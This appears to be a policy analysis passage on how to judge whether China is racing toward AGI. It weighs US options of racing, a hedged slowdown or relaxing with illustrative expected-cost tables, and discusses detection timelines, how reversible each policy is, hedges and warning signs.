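Official language deserves little weight, but analysts still argue about how to read it. In summer 2026 *International Security* published an article that drew conclusions about China's aims from its statements. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) objected in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* that counting words can miss crucial evidence, because Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms. They also argued that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it has taken more risks as it has grown stronger.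 Counting how often Chinese leaders mention AGI has both weaknesses, because they could pursue it under another name and could become more ambitious once they had enough chips.

JISS, an Israeli think tank, favours a similar approach to military warning that puts behaviour before rhetoric. If an adversary keeps preparing while it speaks calmly, analysts should have to explain in writing why the preparations do not make the worst case more likely. On China and AI, the same duty should apply in the other direction, so analysts who believe that China is racing should have to explain why it turned away chips that would help it race.

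The method would have worked fairly well in three of the four historical cases. Analysts using it would have discounted Khrushchev's boasts about missiles and the later Soviet denials of a Moon program, and looked at launchers and launch pads instead. The Allies would have looked for the huge plants that a German bomb required. The method would not have settled the biological weapons case, because neither the treaty nor the buildings proved anything. Some parts of AI development will stay just as uncertain without inspections or well-placed sources. Jervis adds that even perfect inspections cannot rule out a later change of mind, although they can give warning of one.

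Officials may not apply the method well. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders interpret even expensive actions based on what they already believe. It would help if analysts recorded in advance which actions would change their minds and by how much, and if the people estimating China's compute did not start from a view of what China wants.

It also matters who assesses China's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that any government project to build AGI should include a division that tracks adversaries' progress. Such a division would have the same incentive to exaggerate as the Air Force had in 1961, because its parent organisation would grow if the threat seemed larger. An office outside the project would have less reason to exaggerate.

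China's leaders also have to judge American intentions, and can apply the same test. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would make both countries safer, but it would not reassure Beijing much, because even a racing country wants its rival to keep control of its AI. A slowdown that foreign experts could verify would be more convincing, because it would set a racing country back by months.

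## What if the assessment is wrong?

The assessment that China is not pursuing AGI could be wrong in three ways. Beijing could already be pursuing it in secret, it could change course later, or Chinese companies could reach AGI without the state aiming for it. Each error would undermine different US policies. For example, a US government that prepared only for a secret Chinese programme might overlook a company developing AGI openly.

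### Three ways to be wrong

Some American officials already assume that China is hiding its progress. Michael Kuiken sits on the congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. In May 2025 he said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025).

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes how China might hide a large programme. Barath Harithas, who wrote it from the viewpoint of a Chinese planner, suggests the state could gather 100,000 or more chips for one laboratory and house them beside an aluminium smelter or a hydroelectric dam, where heavy power use looks normal. Harithas thinks the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance one to two years late, but gives no calculation for that delay.

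The size of a hidden site has limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can usually find an unconcealed site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. In one test, a program that searched for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below. Nobody can rule out deliberately concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The upper limit is roughly a million chips, because that many of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have no known owner. A single Chinese site could reach that limit only if it held nearly all of them.

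Hiding a cluster is also becoming easier. Based on figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a large naval reactor could power 100,000 H100s without drawing on the public grid. The work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so two years later the same computing power would need about 40% as much electricity.

A secret Chinese race to AGI would most weaken the case for a deep American slowdown, an agreement without inspections, and sales of chips for training. It would do little to weaken the case for AI adoption at home or for exports, which are useful either way.

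A later change of course by China is harder to rule out, because evidence from 2026 cannot settle what Beijing will want in 2029. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities, but that it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley and might never do so. An American breakthrough could speed up this shift. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence.

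If China changed course and began pursuing AGI, choices that Washington cannot undo, such as selling China chips that will run for years, would harm the United States. Slowing US AI development would do less harm, as long as the United States noticed the change and could speed up again.

If Chinese companies reached AGI simply by keeping up with American ones, there would be no decision in Beijing for spies to discover. Only tests of the companies' models would give warning. A US policy that watched the Chinese government and ignored the companies would do badly in this case, as would a slowdown that left American models easy to copy.

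A company that mainly copies can catch up with a slower leader, but it needs its own research to get ahead. The protection this gives the leader may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

### Three policies and what a mistake would cost

Suppose the United States has three options:

- It can race.
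- It can slow down with hedges, which are measures taken in case the assessment is wrong that keep options open at a bearable cost.
- It can relax fully, which means slowing down, lifting chip controls and making no special effort to guard American models or watch Chinese laboratories.

The scores below are illustrative. They measure accidents, war, lost sales and the harm from a Chinese victory on one arbitrary scale, where lower is better.

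| Policy | Cost if China is not racing | Cost if China is racing |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 30 | 40 |
| Slow down with hedges | 10 | 50 |
| Relax fully | 5 | 90 |

Racing carries a loss of 30 even without a rival, because haste causes accidents regardless of who else is developing AI. Slowing down while keeping hedges carries a loss of 10, from delayed benefits and the hedges themselves. That loss is much larger if China is racing, because the United States might react too late. Relaxing fully avoids the loss from the hedges but leaves the country exposed if China is racing.

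If *p* is the probability that China is racing, the expected costs are:

- Race: 30 + 10*p*
- Slow down with hedges: 10 + 40*p*
- Relax fully: 5 + 85*p*

If *p* is the probability that China is racing, the expected loss is 5 + 85*p* from relaxing, 10 + 40*p* from slowing down with hedges, and 30 + 10*p* from racing. Relaxing has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 11%, slowing down with hedges when it is between 11% and 67%, and racing when it is above 67%. At 25%, the expected loss is 20 from slowing down with hedges, about 26 from relaxing, and about 33 from racing.

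Other costs give other thresholds:

| Change to the illustrative costs | Relax if *p* is below | Race if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 11% | 67% |
| Haste is less dangerous (racing costs 20 and 30) | 11% | 33% |
| Haste is more dangerous (racing costs 40 and 50) | 11% | Never |
| A Chinese victory is worse (the second column becomes 45, 90 and 130) | 11% | 31% |
| Hedges cost 5 more, whatever China does | 22% | 50% |
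| Hedges fail (slowing down costs 80 if China is racing) | 33% | 33% |

Slowing down with hedges is the best option between the two thresholds. In the last row, where the hedges do not work, there is no range between the thresholds, so slowing down is never better than both alternatives.

The threshold for racing depends mostly on how dangerous haste is and how bad a Chinese victory would be, so two people can agree about what China is doing and still disagree about policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes this disagreement in six runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND. Participants received intelligence reports that China had launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China or speed up American work. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some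 advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

### Racing a rival that is not racing

In the first table, racing is worse than slowing down by 20 if China is not racing. That difference is mainly the added risk of accidents, which the United States would accept to beat China even though China was not competing. Little of it would be public money. Kuiken put the investment needed for a Manhattan Project for AGI at $10 billion to $30 billion, far less than American companies already spend on AI.

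The benefit may also be smaller than it looks because followers copy the leader, as Lawfare points out. Sullivan and Feldman say that if China were prioritizing adoption, it might occasionally produce a large model just to keep Americans focused on the frontier.

American racing could also make China race. If it did so in half the cases where China would otherwise have held back, the expected loss from racing would rise to 35 + 5*p*, and the threshold for racing would rise from 67% to 71%. The change is small because the table puts the loss from a two-sided race at only 40. Anyone who thinks such a race could lead to war would use a higher number. Above 50, racing would never be the best choice.

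If the US raced unnecessarily, it would find that mistake harder to notice than a mistaken slowdown. Tests would eventually show Chinese models catching up after a slowdown, but if China began racing after the US did, that would seem to justify the US decision to race.

### Would a warning come in time?

A hedged slowdown is safe only under this condition:

time China needs to overtake > time to detect the change + time to respond

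Suppose the United States has a six-month lead in model capability, the low end of Freedom Frequency's estimate, and China's present speed is 1, the same as full American speed. In the earlier example of an emergency order, China raised its speed to about 1.7 by openly moving 400,000 chips from customers to research. By the same square-root rule, adding a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips to the 200,000 already doing research would raise China's speed to about 1.2.

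If half of China's progress came from copying, only the other half would speed up, and the copied half would move at America's pace. The table shows how many months China would then need to catch up.

| What China does | US at half speed | US at 80% speed | US at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its companies keep their present pace | 12 | 30 | Never |
| It adds a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips | 8.6 | 15 | 30 |
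| It openly moves 400,000 chips to research, and half its progress is copied | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| It openly moves 400,000 chips to research and copies nothing | 5 | 6.7 | 8.6 |

An open move would be fairly easy to notice, because many Chinese customers would lose their service. If the United States needed three months to be sure and one month to respond, those four months would be short enough in every row. But in the hardest case, with the United States at half speed, only about one month of its lead would remain. If the US lead were three months, China would draw level in 2.5 months and the condition would fail.

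A hidden cluster is a harder problem. If CSIS is right that discovery could take one to two years, detection and response together would take 13 to 25 months. If the United States slowed to half speed, it would lose its lead long before then. At 80% speed, it would keep its lead for 15 months, which is enough only if it discovered the cluster early. How far the United States can safely slow down therefore depends on how well it can monitor China.

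Moving at full speed would not guarantee safety for the United States. A large open effort by China, without any copying, would erase a six-month US lead in 8.6 months unless the United States also put more chips into research.

Deciding how to respond to a warning takes longer than passing it on. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system that the US government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the White House. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. But in the RAND exercise, participants first had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they disagreed about how much time they had because they defined AGI differently. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

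### Which choices can be undone

Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to ask which policies they could reverse if their view of the future proved wrong. The list below ranks policies from easiest to hardest to reverse. The times are rough judgements.

| Policy | Time needed to reverse it | What the United States could not recover |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on research compute, or a waiting period for new models | Days to weeks, if the law allows it | The progress it had delayed |
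| Required safety tests | Weeks to months | Some sales |
| Support for adoption and exports | One or two budget years | The money spent |
| A treaty with China | The notice period, perhaps a year | Secrets that inspectors had seen |
| Selling advanced chips to China | Days for new sales | Chips already in China, which work for years |
| Racing | Months to stop the spending | The effects of an accident or of a Chinese decision to race |
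| Publishing the weights of a frontier model | Impossible | Control over who uses the model |

A slowdown is among the easiest policies to reverse because the chips, staff and software stay in place. It becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, since researchers may leave and companies may cancel orders for new data centers. Racing is among the hardest to reverse, although Congress could cut its funding in a single vote. China would not have to stop because the United States had, and large programs tend to continue after the original reason for them has gone, as the Manhattan Project did.

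Relaxing fully combines policies that differ in how easily they can be reversed. Washington could drop its extra monitoring of Chinese laboratories and rebuild it later, though it would go some months without that information, but it could not take back a million chips once they were sold. A government that was unsure about China could therefore start with the easily reversible policies and hold off on allowing chip sales until it knew more.

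### The main hedges

Protecting model weights from theft is the most valuable hedge, because a theft would erase the US lead at once and no warning could help. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues, however, that keeping weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. Parrack notes that American laboratories are not on course to achieve it and would probably need government help.

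Strict security would slow the work as well as cost money. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that it could deter the best researchers from joining a project, and notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Partial protection is still worth having if it makes theft slower or easier to detect.

The United States already has the hardware for a reserve of spare compute. In the earlier example, each of four American companies had 450,000 chips doing research and 1.8 million serving customers. To match a Chinese increase in speed to 1.7, a company would have to triple its research chips by taking half of those that serve customers. Until an emergency, customers could use those 900,000 chips under contracts that allow interruption, which would be less wasteful than leaving them idle. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and customers want a 20% discount for accepting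 the risk of interruption, the reserve would cost each company about $3 billion a year.

Both prices are assumptions, and some of the chips would not be linked well enough to train a large model. It is less certain whether the government could legally call on the reserve. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, might allow it, but Hastings-Woodhouse reports disagreement over how far those powers could reach in practice.

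Intelligence on Chinese laboratories would be much cheaper. An office of 200 analysts at $300,000 each would cost $60 million a year, though satellites and agents would add to that. Parts of such a system exist. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* proposed a "watchboard" that tracks Chinese work towards general AI through public sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified sites that house 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. CNAS still recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the abilities of the best models.

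Human sources matter most where satellite monitoring is weak. If China spread training over many small sites, whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose the project, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says governments could have human intelligence gathering in place within a year. But recruiting a well-placed source inside a secret laboratory might take much longer.

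The last main hedge is a law that lets the government lift a slowdown quickly. Amodei's proposal would let an agency lengthen the waiting period for new models. The same agency could also be allowed to suspend the waiting period when it had written evidence that China was racing. Otherwise, Congress would have to act first. If detection took three months and Congress took another six, a United States at half speed would already have lost its lead in the hardest case.

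Such a law would take little work to draft. Companies would profit from an end to the limits and might raise a false alarm, so an independent office should judge the evidence. The law could also set a low threshold for reporting a development and a higher one for acting on it, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for dangerous capabilities. Congress has not passed a slowdown, so this hedge is still hypothetical.

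Chip controls also work as a hedge, because they lengthen the time China would need to overtake the United States. Other measures would help even if every warning failed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against rapidly changing military AI. The aim is for the United States to be able to survive a rival's breakthrough, which would also give it less reason to panic over one. The strategy neither speeds up nor slows down AI development, so a government could adopt it alongside a policy of doing either.

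### Warning signs

A useful warning sign is something China would be more likely to do if it were pursuing AGI than if it were focused on adoption. Each of the signs below also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What was visible in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The state pools compute for one or two laboratories | Regions are sharing spare capacity, as they do with electricity | A national computing network, but no sign that one laboratory has priority |
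| Leading laboratories suddenly stop publishing | They want to protect commercial secrets or prevent misuse | Reports in July that Beijing might restrict foreign access, but Moonshot published its best model's weights in November |
| Spending rises beyond what adoption explains | Demand for cloud services is growing | Spending far below American levels |
| Beijing admits every advanced chip it can get for training | It wants to relieve a shortage until Chinese chips improve | Limits mostly still in place |
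| Chinese models close the gap faster than copying explains | Copying has improved, or American companies are holding models back | A lag on release that fell from 130 days to 64 over three models |

Pooled compute is the sign to watch most closely because China already has some of the infrastructure and institutions it requires. CSIS reports that the national computing network, launched in 2022, aimed for 300 exaflops by 2025, about a thirtieth of what the leading American laboratories were expected to have by the end of 2024. Harithas suspects that China may have chosen the target to look ambitious without alarming Washington. A Party commission set up in 2023 could direct resources to a single project. If it ordered that one laboratory be given priority, that would be stronger evidence that China is pursuing AGI than another increase in the network's size.

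The gap between Chinese and American AI spending gives the clearest baseline for detecting a Chinese push for AGI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A $200 billion one-year programme, like the one in the RAND exercise, would be about 11 times Alibaba's annual figure and hard to explain by cloud sales. A smaller secret programme might not show up in company accounts.

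Chinese companies' work on recursive self-improvement is weak evidence by itself that China is pursuing AGI, because the work saves them money and they discuss it openly. A state order to keep the work secret would be stronger evidence.

No single sign should trigger a change of policy. Suppose each sign is twice as likely to appear if China is racing as if it is not, and an analyst starts with a 25% chance that China is racing. One sign raises the chance to 40%, two raise it to 57%, and three raise it to 73%, which is above the 67% threshold in the first calculation. These numbers assume that the signs are independent. A boom in Chinese chip production could increase spending, expand the national network and improve Chinese models, and an analyst who counted these as three independent signs would overestimate the chance that China is racing, because all three have the same cause.
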